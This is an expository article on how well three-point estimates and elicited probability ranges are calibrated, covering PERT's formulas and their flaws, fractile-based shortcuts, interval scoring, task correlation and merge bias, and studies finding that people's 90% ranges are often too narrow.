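# How well three-point estimates and elicited ranges are calibrated in practice

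## What a three-point estimate claims and how its calibration is checked

A three-point estimate gives a low, a middle and a high value for one uncertain quantity, such as the cost of a bridge or the length of a software job. An elicited range gives only a low and a high value, with a stated chance that the truth lies between them. Project managers, engineers and economists ask experts for such numbers when there is little past data, and people who forecast the arrival of advanced AI often publish their views in this form too. Since the late 1960s, researchers have compared ranges like these with the true answers and have mostly found the ranges too narrow. The comparison takes some care, because an outcome can't contradict three numbers given without stated probabilities.

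### Three numbers for one task

Suppose a developer estimates a task at 4, 6 and 14 days, and it takes 15. Whether she was wrong depends on what she meant by 14. If she meant the longest the task could possibly take, this one result is enough to show she was wrong. If she meant a length that one in ten such tasks would exceed, her estimate allowed for a 15-day task.

Stating the three points as fractiles removes the doubt about what they mean. A fractile, also called a quantile or percentile, is the value that someone thinks the truth has a given probability of falling below. The developer's 10% fractile, or P10, for this task is the number of days she thinks it has a 10% chance of staying under. She thinks the task is equally likely to take more or less time than her P50, and that it has a 10% chance of taking longer than her P90. The range from P10 to P90 is therefore an 80% range. If her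 P10 is 4 days and her P90 is 14, she expects about one such task in ten to finish in under 4 days and about one in ten to take more than 14.

Many people ask for a "minimum" and a "maximum", and the original PERT formula, used in project planning, treats these as limits that the outcome cannot cross. GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods*, guidance from the audit office of the US Congress, warns that the stated minimum and maximum may not be the real ones, and says expert opinion covers only 60 to 85 percent of possible outcomes.

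The 6 is just as ambiguous. It could be the most likely value (the mode), the median (P50) or the mean, which is the average length over many such tasks. The three coincide in a symmetric distribution with one peak, but task lengths are seldom symmetric, since no task takes less than zero days and some take very long. In a triangular distribution that rises from 4 days to a peak at 6 and falls to zero at 14, the mode is 6, the median is about 7.7 and the mean is 8. The chance of finishing within 6 days is only 20%. A manager who takes the 6 to mean a 50% chance has badly misunderstood the developer, though neither has misjudged the work.

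This confusion is common among professionals. According to *How To Make Your Cost Estimate* (2004), by the cost analyst Stephen Book, sponsors of space systems had long demanded a "point estimate" of cost, a term that "was never precisely defined". Some took it to mean the most likely cost, and others the cost with a 50% chance of being enough.

The ambiguity also makes any later check unreliable. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and compared three forecasters. The "statistician" knew the process behind the price and forecast its true mean each day, the "optimist" always forecast 5, and the "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lowest average squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. On average absolute error, however, the pessimist scored slightly better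 than the statistician, at 0.96 against 0.97. The mean minimises squared error while the median minimises absolute error, and in this skewed series the median on any day was less than half the mean. When a fourth forecaster with the statistician's knowledge reported the median instead, the absolute error fell to 0.86. Gneiting concludes that a forecaster must know in advance either which value to report or which score will apply.

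The most likely value, or mode, is harder to score. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, proved that no score makes the honest mode the best answer for every continuous quantity, even if every distribution has a single peak. For example, two nearly flat distributions between 4 and 14 days, one with a barely visible peak at 5 and the other at 13, predict practically the same outcomes. Any score therefore has practically the same average under both, yet it would have to make 5 the best answer for one and 13 for the other. For whole-number counts, a fixed penalty for every answer that is not exactly right does work. A developer who estimates in whole days could use it, but a guess of 6 would receive the same penalty whether the task took 7 days or 60. The median (P50) avoids these problems, and anyone can check it by counting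 whether outcomes exceed it half the time.

### Hit rate, calibration and overprecision

When the ends of a range are fractiles, the first check is to count how often the range contains the true value. The share of ranges that do is the hit rate, which *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) calls the coverage rate. Calibration is agreement between the stated probability and the observed frequency, so a calibrated person's 80% ranges contain the truth 80% of the time. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, apply the same idea to single fractiles, so across many estimates the truth should fall below the P25 a quarter of the time. Most of the early experiments they reviewed asked for the 1% and 99% fractiles and measured the surprise index, the share of true values that fell outside them, which should be 2%.

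Overprecision means giving ranges too narrow for what one knows, so that the hit rate falls below the stated level. A low hit rate can also come from ranges that are wide enough but set too low. Suppose two developers give 80% ranges that contain the outcome only 60% of the time. One misses equally often on both sides because her ranges are too narrow. The other misses only when tasks run longer than his upper bound, so he may need to shift his ranges up rather than widen them. Counting the misses above and below the range separately distinguishes these cases, which the hit rate alone cannot do.

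*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three errors that psychologists call "overconfidence", with examples from a ten-question quiz. A student who thinks he got five answers right when he got three has overestimated his performance. A student who thinks her score was the best in the class when half the class beat her has overplaced herself. If a hundred students are each at least 90% sure they scored below 5, and twenty of them scored above 5, their judgments are overprecise. These students are too sure that they scored low, so overprecision does not require an inflated opinion of oneself.

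These faults need to be separated because they do not always occur together. On hard tasks, people overestimate their own scores yet believe that others did better; on easy tasks, both tendencies reverse. Moore and Healy found overprecision more persistent than either. They also found that much of the older evidence could not distinguish overestimation from overprecision, since roughly 74% of the studies of overestimation asked people how sure they were of a single answer. Someone who is too sure that absinthe is a liqueur rather than a precious stone overrates both his performance and the precision of his knowledge. Asking for a range for a numerical quantity separates the two, because a person can give a very narrow range around a very pessimistic figure.

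### Scoring the width and the misses together

A forecaster can match the stated hit rate without knowing anything. If eight of ten 80% ranges run from zero to a million days and the other two are certain to miss, exactly eight will contain the outcome. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* therefore gives the rule that ranges should be as narrow as possible while still covering the stated share of outcomes.

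The interval score puts both demands into one number. For a range from *l* to *u* and an outcome *y*, it is

$$S = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l - y,\ 0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y - u,\ 0)$$

where α is the probability left outside the range, and lower is better. The forecaster pays the width in every case. If the outcome lies outside, she also pays the distance by which she missed, multiplied by 2/α. For an 80% range α is 0.2 and the multiplier is 10. When the task takes 15 days, a range of 8 to 12 scores 4 for its width plus 10 times a miss of 3, which makes 34. A range of 5 to 16 contains the outcome and scores only its width, 11. The developer's own 4 to 14 scores 20. Had the task taken 10 days, the order would have changed: 4 for the range of 8 to 12, 10 for hers, and 11 for the widest.

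The multiplier makes the score proper, which means the developer gets her best expected score by reporting her honest beliefs. Suppose she is deciding whether to move her upper end from 14 days to 15. The extra day of width adds 1 point to her penalty whatever happens, but removes 10 points if the task takes 15 days or longer. The move lowers her expected penalty if the chance of that is greater than one in ten. She should therefore keep raising the upper end until exactly a tenth of the probability lies above it, which is the definition of P90. The same reasoning puts the lower end at P10.

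Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, applied the interval score to forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in the United States that American and international research groups were submitting to a shared collection, and showed how to extend it to several ranges and a median. With one 80% range and a median, their weighted version adds half the distance between median and outcome to a tenth of the interval score, then divides the sum by 1.5. For the estimate of 4, 6 and 14 days and an outcome of 15, the result is (4.5 + 2)/1.5, or about 4.3, provided that 6 was a median. A more cautious 6, 9 and 16 would have scored about 2.7. Epidemic modellers still use this approach. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026), for example, uses both the 80% interval score and a weighted one.

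Since the score is a sum, an evaluator can split it into width, misses below and misses above to see whether a forecaster's penalty comes from vagueness, pessimism or optimism. But the score is in the units of the quantity, so one 500-day project can outweigh fifty week-long tasks. Bracher and colleagues found the same problem with forecasts over longer horizons, which can dominate an average, and advise looking at each horizon separately. The hit rate is also still necessary because no value of the score means "calibrated". A total of 20 can be judged only against another forecaster's score on the same outcomes.

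### How many outcomes a verdict needs

A calibrated person who gives ten 80% ranges should expect eight hits, meaning ranges that contain the truth, but the count varies by chance. They will get six or fewer about 12% of the time and five or fewer about 3% of the time, so five hits are fair grounds for suspicion but six are not. Ten ranges also often fail to reveal overconfidence. Someone whose 80% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time will get five or fewer hits in only about 37% of cases. Fifty ranges distinguish the two people much better, since the calibrated person will get 34 hits or fewer about 3% of the time and the overconfident person about 90% of the time.

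These figures assume that the outcomes are independent. Ten tasks in one project can all slip because the same supplier failed, and together they then provide little more evidence than one task would. Quizzes have a similar problem. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn against giving a few questions to many people, because nearly everyone may get the same misleading question wrong (whether potatoes come from Ireland or Bolivia, say), and a thousand wrong answers to it are not a thousand independent pieces of evidence about calibration.

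A single forecast can hardly be checked on its own. A calibrated forecaster's 80% ranges miss one time in five, so one miss is weak evidence of poor calibration. A hit is even weaker evidence of good calibration, because it is only 1.6 times as likely from a calibrated forecaster as from one whose 80% ranges contain the truth half the time. As Lichtenstein and colleagues point out, a proposition that someone judges 70% likely can turn out false without discrediting the judgment, but if the same person gives 70% to 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 are true, the judgments are clearly miscalibrated. A miss by a 98% range is stronger evidence, because a calibrated forecaster's 98% ranges miss only one time in fifty, but most one-off forecasts don't include ranges that wide. Anyone judging a single forecast therefore has to use other evidence, above all how the same person or method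 did on other questions.

### Fixing the probability or fixing the value

A questioner can elicit the same distribution in two ways. One is a fixed-probability question, which gives a probability and asks for the value, such as "What length do you think this task has a 10% chance of exceeding?" The other is a fixed-value question, such as "How likely is it that this task takes more than 14 days?" Logically, both kinds of answer give the same information, so a developer whose P90 is 14 days should answer 10% to the second question. Lichtenstein and colleagues note that any uncertain quantity can be translated this way. For example, "the population of Brazil" can become a statement that Brazil has more than 85 million people.

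People often give different distributions depending on whether they are asked for values at set probabilities or probabilities at set values. Lichtenstein and colleagues report a 1975 experiment by Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards, in which small groups of students judged twenty quantities. When students gave values for set probabilities, 34% of the true answers fell outside the 98% range, compared with 5% when they gave probabilities for set values. The groups had only seven to nine members each, but the gap is very large. Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, found a much smaller difference in the same direction. Asking for probabilities at set values gave slightly but consistently more accurate results and took a little less time, and most participants preferred it. Murphy and Winkler found the opposite among weather forecasters.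 In two experiments on the next day's high temperature, the five forecasters who gave values for set probabilities were better calibrated than the four who gave probabilities for ranges of a set width.

The advantage of fixed values, where it appears, may come partly from hints in the values themselves. A respondent who hears a question about 25 million Canadians can reasonably guess that the answer is not 2 million or 200 million. Asking for a P10 and a P90 gives no such hint.

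## Turning three numbers into a distribution and adding up tasks

A planner with three numbers for each task usually wants a figure for the whole project, such as its likely end date or the chance of meeting a deadline. This means turning each set of three numbers into a distribution and then combining the distributions. The best-known method for both steps comes from a US Navy missile programme of the 1950s. Its formulas require the low and high values to be the extremes of what can happen, but many people enter P10 and P90 instead, which makes the project's range far narrower than their estimates imply.

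### The Polaris formulas

In January 1958 the Navy's Special Projects Office, which was developing the Polaris submarine-launched missile, set up a team with the consultants Booz, Allen & Hamilton and the missile maker Lockheed. Its job was to find a better way of judging whether the programme was on schedule. The team thought it might have to track more than 5,000 events, and the engineers had said that the only realistic way to predict development work was to give a range of times. The U.S. Navy's *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958) sets out the method, PERT, named after the report. *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation* (Malcolm, Roseboom and colleagues, 1959) then described it to a wider readership.

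The engineer in charge of each task gave three times. The "likely" time was the mode. The optimistic time was one that the engineer had practically no hope of beating. The pessimistic time gave the team more trouble, because nobody can guarantee a date for a piece of research, and it settled on a length that one in a hundred similar tasks might need. If *a* is the optimistic time, *m* the likely one and *b* the pessimistic one, the formulas are

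$$\text{mean} = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{b - a}{6}$$

The standard deviation measures how far outcomes typically fall from the mean. For the developer's estimate of 4, 6 and 14 days, the mean is (4 + 24 + 14)/6 = 7 days and the standard deviation is (14 − 4)/6, or 1.67 days.

To derive these formulas, the team began with a rule of thumb that the standard deviation of a distribution with one peak is roughly a sixth of its range. It then needed a curve that ends at *a* and *b* and peaks at *m*, and chose the beta distribution, a family of curves between two fixed limits that can lean either way. The limits, the peak and the standard deviation together determine one beta curve. Finding its mean requires solving a cubic equation, which was inconvenient to repeat thousands of times, so the team solved it for five positions of the peak and found that the answers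 lay almost on a straight line, which became the formula for the mean. The approximation is close here, since the exact mean of the beta curve for 4, 6 and 14 is 6.93 days.

The team had much less basis for its choice of curve. The U.S. Navy report says that the beta distribution "was dictated by intuition because empirical evidence is lacking". The formula puts the mean a third of the way from the likely time to the midpoint of the range (from 6 towards 9, in the developer's case), but the team wrote that one-half or one-tenth of the way might be better. It made the fraction adjustable in the computer program and planned to revise it as actual times came in. The published account puzzled users, and Clark, who co-wrote the 1959 article, was most often asked where its statements about the distribution came from. He answered in *The PERT Model for the Distribution of an Activity Time* (1962),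 explaining that a non-mathematician had written the article's analytic details.

Grubbs (1962), in *Attempts to Validate Certain PERT Statistics or 'Picking on PERT'*, called the conditions under which a beta distribution satisfies both formulas "rather restrictive". Both formulas are exact for a beta curve only if its peak is halfway along the range or about 15% of the way in from either end. For a range of 4 to 14 days, the most likely time would have to be about 5.5, exactly 9 or about 12.5 days.

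In *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions* (1964), MacCrimmon and Ryavec separated three possible sources of error in a single task: the beta curve, the two formulas, and the imprecision of the engineer's own three times. The developer's task illustrates how large the first can be. A curve that runs from 4 to 14 days with a single peak at 6 can have a mean anywhere between about 5 and 10 days, depending on how much probability lies on each side of the peak. Its standard deviation can be anything from almost zero to about 3 days. PERT's mean of 7 and standard deviation of 1.67 are reasonable, but the three estimates don't determine them. In *Monte Carlo Methods and the PERT Problem* (1963), Van Slyke thought the assumptions "highly arbitrary" and advised readers not to take them too seriously.

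### Dividing by six

The divisor in the second formula causes more error than the choice of curve. Dividing the width of the range by 6 is reasonable if practically every outcome falls inside it. But if the developer meant 4 and 14 days as her P10 and P90, the standard deviation is much larger. The table shows the result for four readings of her range. The last three rows use the normal (bell-shaped) curve.

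| What 4 and 14 mean | Outcomes between them | Divide the width by | Standard deviation (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The extreme ends, by PERT's rule | all | 6 | 1.67 |
| P1 and P99 | 98% | 4.65 | 2.15 |
| P5 and P95 | 90% | 3.29 | 3.04 |
| P10 and P90 | 80% | 2.56 | 3.90 |

If the ends of her range are P10 and P90, the standard deviation is about 3.9 days, more than twice PERT's. The Navy's own one-in-a-hundred definition of the pessimistic time also implies a divisor smaller than 6. GAO estimates that expert opinion covers 60 to 85 percent of possible outcomes, which would put the divisor between about 1.7 and 2.9 and her standard deviation between about 3.5 and 6 days.

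Putting a P10 and a P90 into the PERT formulas therefore adds overprecision that was not in the original estimate. The developer gave an 80% range of 4 to 14 days. The beta curve that PERT fits to her numbers has an 80% range of about 5 to 9 days, and it assigns no probability to a task longer than 14 days, though she thought the chance was one in ten. PERT's mean of 7 days is also too low. A formula designed for a P10, a most likely value and a P90 gives about 8.5 days when her most likely value is 6. Even if she is perfectly calibrated, a planner who uses PERT on her numbers will repeatedly see tasks run over.

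This mistake is easy to find in current advice. The *Three-Point Estimation Guide*, an online guide for software teams, gives the pessimistic case a probability of about 10%, yet divides the range by 6. Its example is a login feature estimated to take 3, 5 or 10 days, where 10 days allows for major problems. The guide's formulas give 95% confidence that the work will take between 3.16 and 7.84 days, which contradicts a 10% chance of it taking 10 days.

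### The triangular distribution

The main alternative to the beta curve is the triangular distribution, whose mean is the simple average of the three numbers. For the developer's task, the mean is 8 days and the standard deviation is about 2.2 days. Smith (2026), in *Approaches for estimating activity durations and probabilities*, lists both this average and PERT's weighted average among the techniques planners have widely used.

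If 4 and 14 are the P10 and P90, a triangle drawn from 4 to 14 has the same error as PERT, but a smaller one. The fix is a triangle with a tenth of its area below 4 and a tenth above 14. With the peak at 6, that triangle runs from about 1 day to nearly 19 days. Its mean is 8.6 days and its standard deviation is 3.7, close to the figures for a P10 and P90 in the previous section. Users of software that asks for a "minimum" and a "maximum" have to know to make this correction themselves.

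### Shortcuts that start from fractiles

In the 1970s and 1980s, decision analysts looked for formulas that start from fractiles, which people can define exactly. In the best-known comparison, *Three-Point Approximations for Continuous Random Variables*, Keefer and Bodily (1983) gave each formula the exact values it required for 78 beta distributions of many shapes, then compared its results with the true mean and variance (the square of the standard deviation).

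Two of the formulas replace the whole distribution with three possible outcomes and a probability for each:

- Pearson-Tukey, after the statisticians Egon Pearson and John Tukey, puts probabilities of 0.185, 0.63 and 0.185 on P5, P50 and P95.
- Swanson's rule puts 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 on P10, P50 and P90.

The weight on P5 is larger than 5% because that point represents a range of low outcomes, including those between P5 and the middle. If 6 is the developer's median, Swanson's rule gives a mean of 0.3 × 4 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.3 × 14 = 7.8 days and a standard deviation of about 4.1. The errors below are percentages of the true value, ignoring sign.

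| Method | Mean: average error | Mean: worst error | Variance: average error | Variance: worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERT | 41.7% | 451% | 549% | 5,506% |
| Triangle between the extremes | 95.5% | 951% | 1,040% | 10,928% |
| Pearson-Tukey | 0.02% | 0.07% | 0.46% | 1.6% |
| Swanson | 0.05% | 0.33% | 2.7% | 11.1% |

In the worst case, a task could take anything from 0 to 100 days but nearly always takes a few days, with a peak at 1.7 and a mean of 3.2. PERT gives a mean of 17.8 days and the triangle gives 33.9, because both average in the 100. With the true minimum and maximum, PERT also overstates the variance in all but a few of the 78 cases, whereas it understates the variance with a P10 and a P90.

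That makes the test somewhat harsh on PERT as people use it, since hardly anyone would name 100 days as the maximum for such a task. But the formula still has a problem, because its result depends on how far into the tail each estimator goes, which nobody records. Later work supports the change to fractiles. *Better Estimation of PERT Activity Time Parameters* (1993) reports that other three-point formulas are several orders of magnitude more accurate than PERT's on beta distributions, provided that the inputs are accurate. *Determining the Accuracy of the Triangular and PERT Distributions* (2023) reports that curves defined by the median tend to fit better than curves defined by the mode.

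Both shortcuts fail on very skewed quantities. Roy Swanson proposed his rule in an internal Exxon memo in 1972 as a way to find the mean of a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell shape. Robert Megill, who first published the rule in 1977, warned against using it when the skew is high. Keefer and Bodily found that for a lognormal about as wide as the developer's, with a P90 about 3.5 times the P10, Swanson's variance is 20% too low and Pearson-Tukey's is 6% too low, while both means are nearly exact. When the P90 is about 13 times the P10, Swanson's variance is 60% too low and Pearson-Tukey's is 37% too low, and their means are off by 5% and 1.5%. At a ratio of about 47, Swanson's rule underestimates the mean by 19% and the variance by 90%.

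Hammond and Bickel (2013), in *Reexamining Discrete Approximations to Continuous Distributions*, extended the comparison to about 2,800 shapes. Pearson-Tukey was generally the best of the fixed shortcuts. Among shapes with a long tail on one side, it understated the variance by 4.5% on average, compared with 17% for Swanson and 30% for a third rule, which puts weights of 25%, 50% and 25% on P10, P50 and P90. Oil and gas companies use that third rule heavily, although McNamee and Celona offered it only as a first approximation in the book that introduced it. None of the shortcuts suits a U-shaped distribution, in which the outcome tends to fall near one end or the other. For example, a permit might arrive either this week or after a year-long appeal, and the middle value describes that situation poorly.

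Three points also give little information about particular thresholds. Pearson-Tukey puts no probability between the median and P95, so it cannot give the chance that the developer's task will fit into a ten-day gap. For such questions, Keefer and Bodily advise asking for enough fractiles to draw a smooth curve. They also acknowledge that P5 and P95 are harder to judge than P10 and P90, which is a reason to choose Swanson's rule despite its larger errors.

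These error figures all assume that the input percentiles are accurate, and that assumption matters more than the choice between the two rules. If the developer's 80% range contains the outcome only half the time, her 4 and 14 are closer to a P25 and a P75. The standard deviation should then be about 7.4 days, nearly twice what an accurate formula gives if it treats them as a P10 and a P90.

### Adding up twenty tasks

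Suppose a project consists of twenty tasks like the developer's, done one after another. Means can be added, so with PERT's figures the expected length is 20 × 7 = 140 days. The most likely values add up to only 120 days. The chance of finishing within that time is below 1% on PERT's figures, because each task has more room to run long than to run short. This alone explains some overruns, since a manager who adds up twenty honest "most likely" answers gets a total that the project is very unlikely to meet.

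Standard deviations don't add in the same way. If the tasks are independent, so that the length of one provides no information about another, their variances add. The standard deviation of the total is then 1.67 × √20, or about 7.5 days. A few long tasks usually offset a few short ones, and the uncertainty shrinks from 24% of the mean for one task to 5% for the project. If the tasks tend to run long together, there is less to offset. When every pair has the same correlation ρ, the variance of the total is

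$$\text{Var} = n\sigma^2\,[1 + (n-1)\rho]$$

where *n* is the number of tasks and σ the standard deviation of each. Twenty tasks make 190 pairs, so even a modest correlation has a large effect. At ρ = 0.3 the bracket is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, and the standard deviation rises to about 19 days. One can picture a correlation of 0.3 as shared causes, such as a weak supplier or an over-hopeful estimator, that account for 30% of the variance of every task. More tasks cannot average those causes away. With independent tasks the uncertainty keeps falling as a share of the total, whereas at ρ = 0.3 it never drops below about 13%.

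Planners nevertheless often add variances as if tasks were independent. The *Three-Point Estimation Guide* does so without mentioning the condition, though *PERT Assumptions and Calculations*, in the SAS software manual, states that the analysis is valid only for independent estimates. Planners do this partly because asking experts about correlation is laborious. To measure how six quantities vary together, Keefer and Bodily would have the expert judge 138 fractiles, even with a shortcut, because each quantity has to be judged again for several values of the others.

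If planners assume that tasks are independent, splitting them also makes the project's total look more certain. If the developer breaks each task into four equal parts and scales her three numbers down to match, the project has eighty parts and its calculated standard deviation falls from 7.5 days to 3.7, even though she has learned nothing new about the work. Splitting can still be useful. The U.S. Navy team preferred fine detail because published schedules were coarse, so engineers who estimated small pieces of work were less likely to repeat the official dates. Someone who splits tasks for this reason needs to include the correlation between the pieces in the calculation.

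The errors compound. PERT with independent tasks gives the twenty-task project a mean of 140 days and a P90 of about 150. Treating 4 and 14 in the same estimates as P10 and P90, keeping 6 as the most likely value, and assuming a correlation of 0.3 between tasks raises the mean to about 170 days and the P90 to nearly 230.

### Where paths meet

Most projects run several chains of tasks at once, and a later step, such as a first test flight, has to wait for all of them. If two independent chains each have a 50% chance of being ready on time, the chance that both are ready is 25%. With four such chains, it is about 6%. With ten, it is about one in a thousand, so the project is almost certain to be late even if every team correctly reports a 50% chance of being on time.

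PERT ignores this. It uses the mean and variance of the chain with the longest expected time, the "critical path", for the whole project, as if no other chain could delay it. The U.S. Navy team knew that this made its expected times too short. In its example, two parallel activities each take 12 months on average, with a standard deviation of one month. The later of the two finishes after about 12.5 months on average, but the procedure gives 12. For the Polaris programme as a whole, the team guessed very roughly that the bias might be a couple of months. It kept the method because the computation was manageable and because managers could use the critical path to see which delays mattered most.

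Van Slyke showed that the bias always makes estimated completion times too short. A project takes as long as its longest chain of tasks, and the average length of the longest chain over many possible outcomes can never be less than the largest of the chains' average lengths. His example of two parallel activities shows that the error has no upper limit, since it grows with their uncertainty. A second fault is that a single critical path can direct managers' attention to the wrong tasks, because any of several chains may turn out to be the longest. The 1966 paper *A Statistical Theory for PERT Critical Path Analysis* describes the same two faults, optimistic completion times and wrongly identified critical paths.

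Correlation widens the range for a chain of tasks, but it makes delay less likely where chains merge. Chains delayed by the same causes tend to be late together, and the merge is late whether one chain is late or both. At a correlation of 0.3 between two chains with bell-shaped distributions, the chance that both are on time rises from 25% to about 30%. The planner therefore can't correct for correlation with one simple allowance.

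Van Slyke's answer was simulation. A computer draws a length for each task from its distribution, finds the longest chain, records the project's length and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs that finish by a given date estimates the chance of meeting it. With about 10,000 runs, the estimated mean has a 95% probability of being within 0.02 standard deviations of its true value. Van Slyke called the share of runs in which a task lies on the longest chain its "criticality index", and thought it a better guide for managers than a single critical path. The method works with any shape of distribution and can include correlation between tasks. *PERT Completion Times Revisited* applied simulation to examples from two textbooks and found errors in PERT large enough to raise serious doubts about its usefulness for estimating project length. Some governments set project budgets at the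 P50 and P85 of simulated totals, so comparing those budgets with final costs can test the method.

Simulation removes the merging error and doesn't assume the total is normally distributed, but it doesn't improve the estimates themselves. Van Slyke considered the problems of collecting data "just as grievous" as before, if not worse, because the result now depends on the whole shape of each task's distribution.

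### What no sum contains

A forgotten task adds nothing to the total's mean or standard deviation, so the total looks as certain as it would if the list were complete. Suppose that the project needs 23 tasks, averaging 7 days each, and the planner has listed only 20. The real expected length is 161 days, which is 21 days above the planned mean. That is nearly three of PERT's standard deviations for independent tasks, so the chance of an outcome that late is roughly one in 400 under the plan. Widening the ranges on the 20 listed tasks would be an odd remedy, because each of those estimates may be sound.

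The other omission is shocks that affect many tasks at once, which PERT's instructions left out on purpose. The U.S. Navy team asked for a time that the task would not exceed "barring 'acts of God'", meaning events that no reasonable plan would anticipate, such as wrecks and unusual strikes. If a research project failed after all the experts had expected it to succeed, the team counted that as an act of God too. The estimator was to allow time for a failure and a fresh start only where the experts disagreed. An engineer who followed these instructions perfectly would therefore leave out the surprises that delay research most.

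A planner can add such a shock as a separate item. For example, a 10% chance of a strike that stops all work for 60 days would lengthen the expected duration of the twenty independent tasks by only 6 days, but raise the standard deviation from 7.5 days to about 19.5. A correlation of 0.3 between every pair of tasks would raise it slightly less.

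## How often ranges contain the answer in quizzes and software work

In general-knowledge quizzes, ranges that people were 90% sure of have typically contained the truth 30% to 60% of the time, and the few software studies found similar or worse results. This matters because every formula that turns a P10 and a P90 into a distribution assumes that the two numbers are accurate. Researchers have mostly checked this with quizzes, because the answers are already known and one person can give dozens of ranges in a sitting. Software work is a more realistic test, since developers estimate tasks that they then carry out.

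### General-knowledge questions

In the late 1960s, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students at Harvard Business School to estimate quantities found in almanacs. One group gave a P1 and a P99 for each quantity, and these 98% ranges contained the true value in 54% of 880 cases.

Alpert and Raiffa gave other groups different instructions. When they asked for the 0.1% and 99.9% fractiles, 40% of the true values fell outside the range. The share was 47% when they asked for a "minimum" and a "maximum", as many project planners do, and 38% when they asked for values that would be "astonishingly" low or high. So the ranges contained the true value 53% to 62% of the time, whether people were asked for a 98% range or one that should almost never miss.

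By 1982, when Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips updated their review, about a dozen teams had run experiments of this kind. In most of the experiments that asked for a P1 and a P99, between 20% and 50% of the true values fell outside that range. The reviewers concluded that people's distributions tend to be too narrow and that the extreme fractiles are especially unreliable.

Quizzes can make people look more overconfident than they are if the questions were chosen for their surprising answers. For example, a quiz writer may be more likely to ask for a country's population if most people would guess it wrong, and then even a calibrated person's 90% ranges would miss more than one time in ten. Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999) drew their questions at random from many subjects, and their participants' 90% ranges still contained the answer less than 45% of the time. When they asked people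 to choose between two answers and say how sure they were, they found little overconfidence. Surprising questions may therefore explain some of the overconfidence that older studies found in choices between answers, but they don't explain narrow ranges.

If people's errors follow a bell curve, a range that contains the truth 45% of the time would have to be about 2.75 times as wide to contain it 90% of the time. Klayman and colleagues' result is typical. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) gives 30% to 60% as the usual hit rate for 90% ranges and cites ten years of further experiments, including those in which Soll and Klayman varied the form of the question.

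### The same people at 50%, 70% and 90%

Most of these experiments tested only very high levels of confidence. In *Coherence and Consistency of Investors' Probability Judgments*, Budescu and Du (2007) gave participants information about a random sample of stocks and asked each participant for a median and for 50%, 70% and 90% ranges. The 90% ranges were too narrow, the 70% ranges were about right and the 50% ranges were too wide.

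This pattern appears when people change the width of their ranges too little as the stated confidence level changes. In a bell curve, the 90% range is about 2.4 times as wide as the 50% range. Someone who gives the same range at every level, and whose ranges contain the outcome 70% of the time, will look overconfident when asked for 90% ranges, calibrated when asked for 70% and underconfident when asked for 50%. Budescu and Du's participants made a mild form of this error, since their judgments were only slightly miscalibrated in most cases.

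McKenzie and colleagues cite a 1982 study by Tomassini and others in which professional auditors estimated account balances in financial statements. The auditors were underconfident in their 50% and 80% ranges, while their 98% ranges contained the true balance 93% of the time. Tomassini's team had trained them in detail beforehand, so auditing experience alone may not explain their good results.

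The Harvard students' 50% ranges, unlike those of Budescu and Du's participants, were too narrow as well, containing only about a third of the true values. One possible reason is that Budescu and Du's participants had information about each stock in front of them, whereas a quiz answer can be wrong by a factor of ten. When the centre of the range is that far off, a small change in width makes little difference.

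Budescu and Du also asked their participants how likely each stock was to reach a given price, which is a fixed-value question. They converted the ranges into probabilities to score both kinds of answer the same way, and found no evidence that either was better calibrated. Earlier experiments had given conflicting results about which kind of question works better, so the advantage of fixed values may depend on the setting.

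### What experts gain

Most quiz participants were undergraduates answering questions on subjects they knew little about, such as the length of an Asian elephant's pregnancy. McKenzie and colleagues tested whether people who know a subject give better ranges. They gave 40 questions to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals. Half of the questions were about the university and half were about the IT industry, so each group served as experts on one half and novices on the other. This design separates the effect of knowledge from other differences between the groups, such as age. The instructions asked for 90% ranges and told participants to expect about four misses in 40 questions, but they missed about 24.

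On questions whose answer was a percentage, such as the share of students who came from San Diego, the experts' hit rate was 44% and the novices' was 41%, a difference small enough to be chance. The middles of the experts' ranges were closer to the truth, which raises the hit rate, but their ranges were also narrower, which lowers it, and the two effects almost cancelled out.

On questions that asked for a quantity, experts' ranges contained the answer somewhat more often than those of the novices, who were students (43% against 36%). The experts' ranges were again better centred but not reliably narrower. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the size of the IT figures caused the difference. The true values for the IT questions averaged more than 27 billion, and the students gave ranges far too narrow for numbers of that size.

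Expertise still has value when the hit rate stays the same. Suppose an expert's ranges are half as wide as a novice's and the truth lies half as far from their centres. Their hit rates are the same, but the expert's interval score is half the novice's, and lower scores are better. The expert's "90%" is no more trustworthy, though, which other people don't seem to know. McKenzie and colleagues asked 136 more students to predict the results for the percentage questions. The students expected hit rates of about 75% for experts and 48% for novices, which was roughly right for novices but far too optimistic for experts.

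Professionals' ranges in their own field also contain the answer less often than their stated confidence implies. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 1992 article in which Russo and Schoemaker reported hit rates of 40% to 60% for the 90% and 95% ranges of professionals in advertising, petroleum and money management. Önkal and colleagues found in 2003 that experts forecasting exchange rates had no higher hit rate than well-informed novices, and that both groups' 90% ranges had hit rates between 40% and 56%. Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken (2004), in *Better Sure than Safe?*, name weather forecasters, expert bridge players and people who bet on horse races as exceptions. These groups all make many similar predictions and soon learn the outcomes.

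### Software tasks

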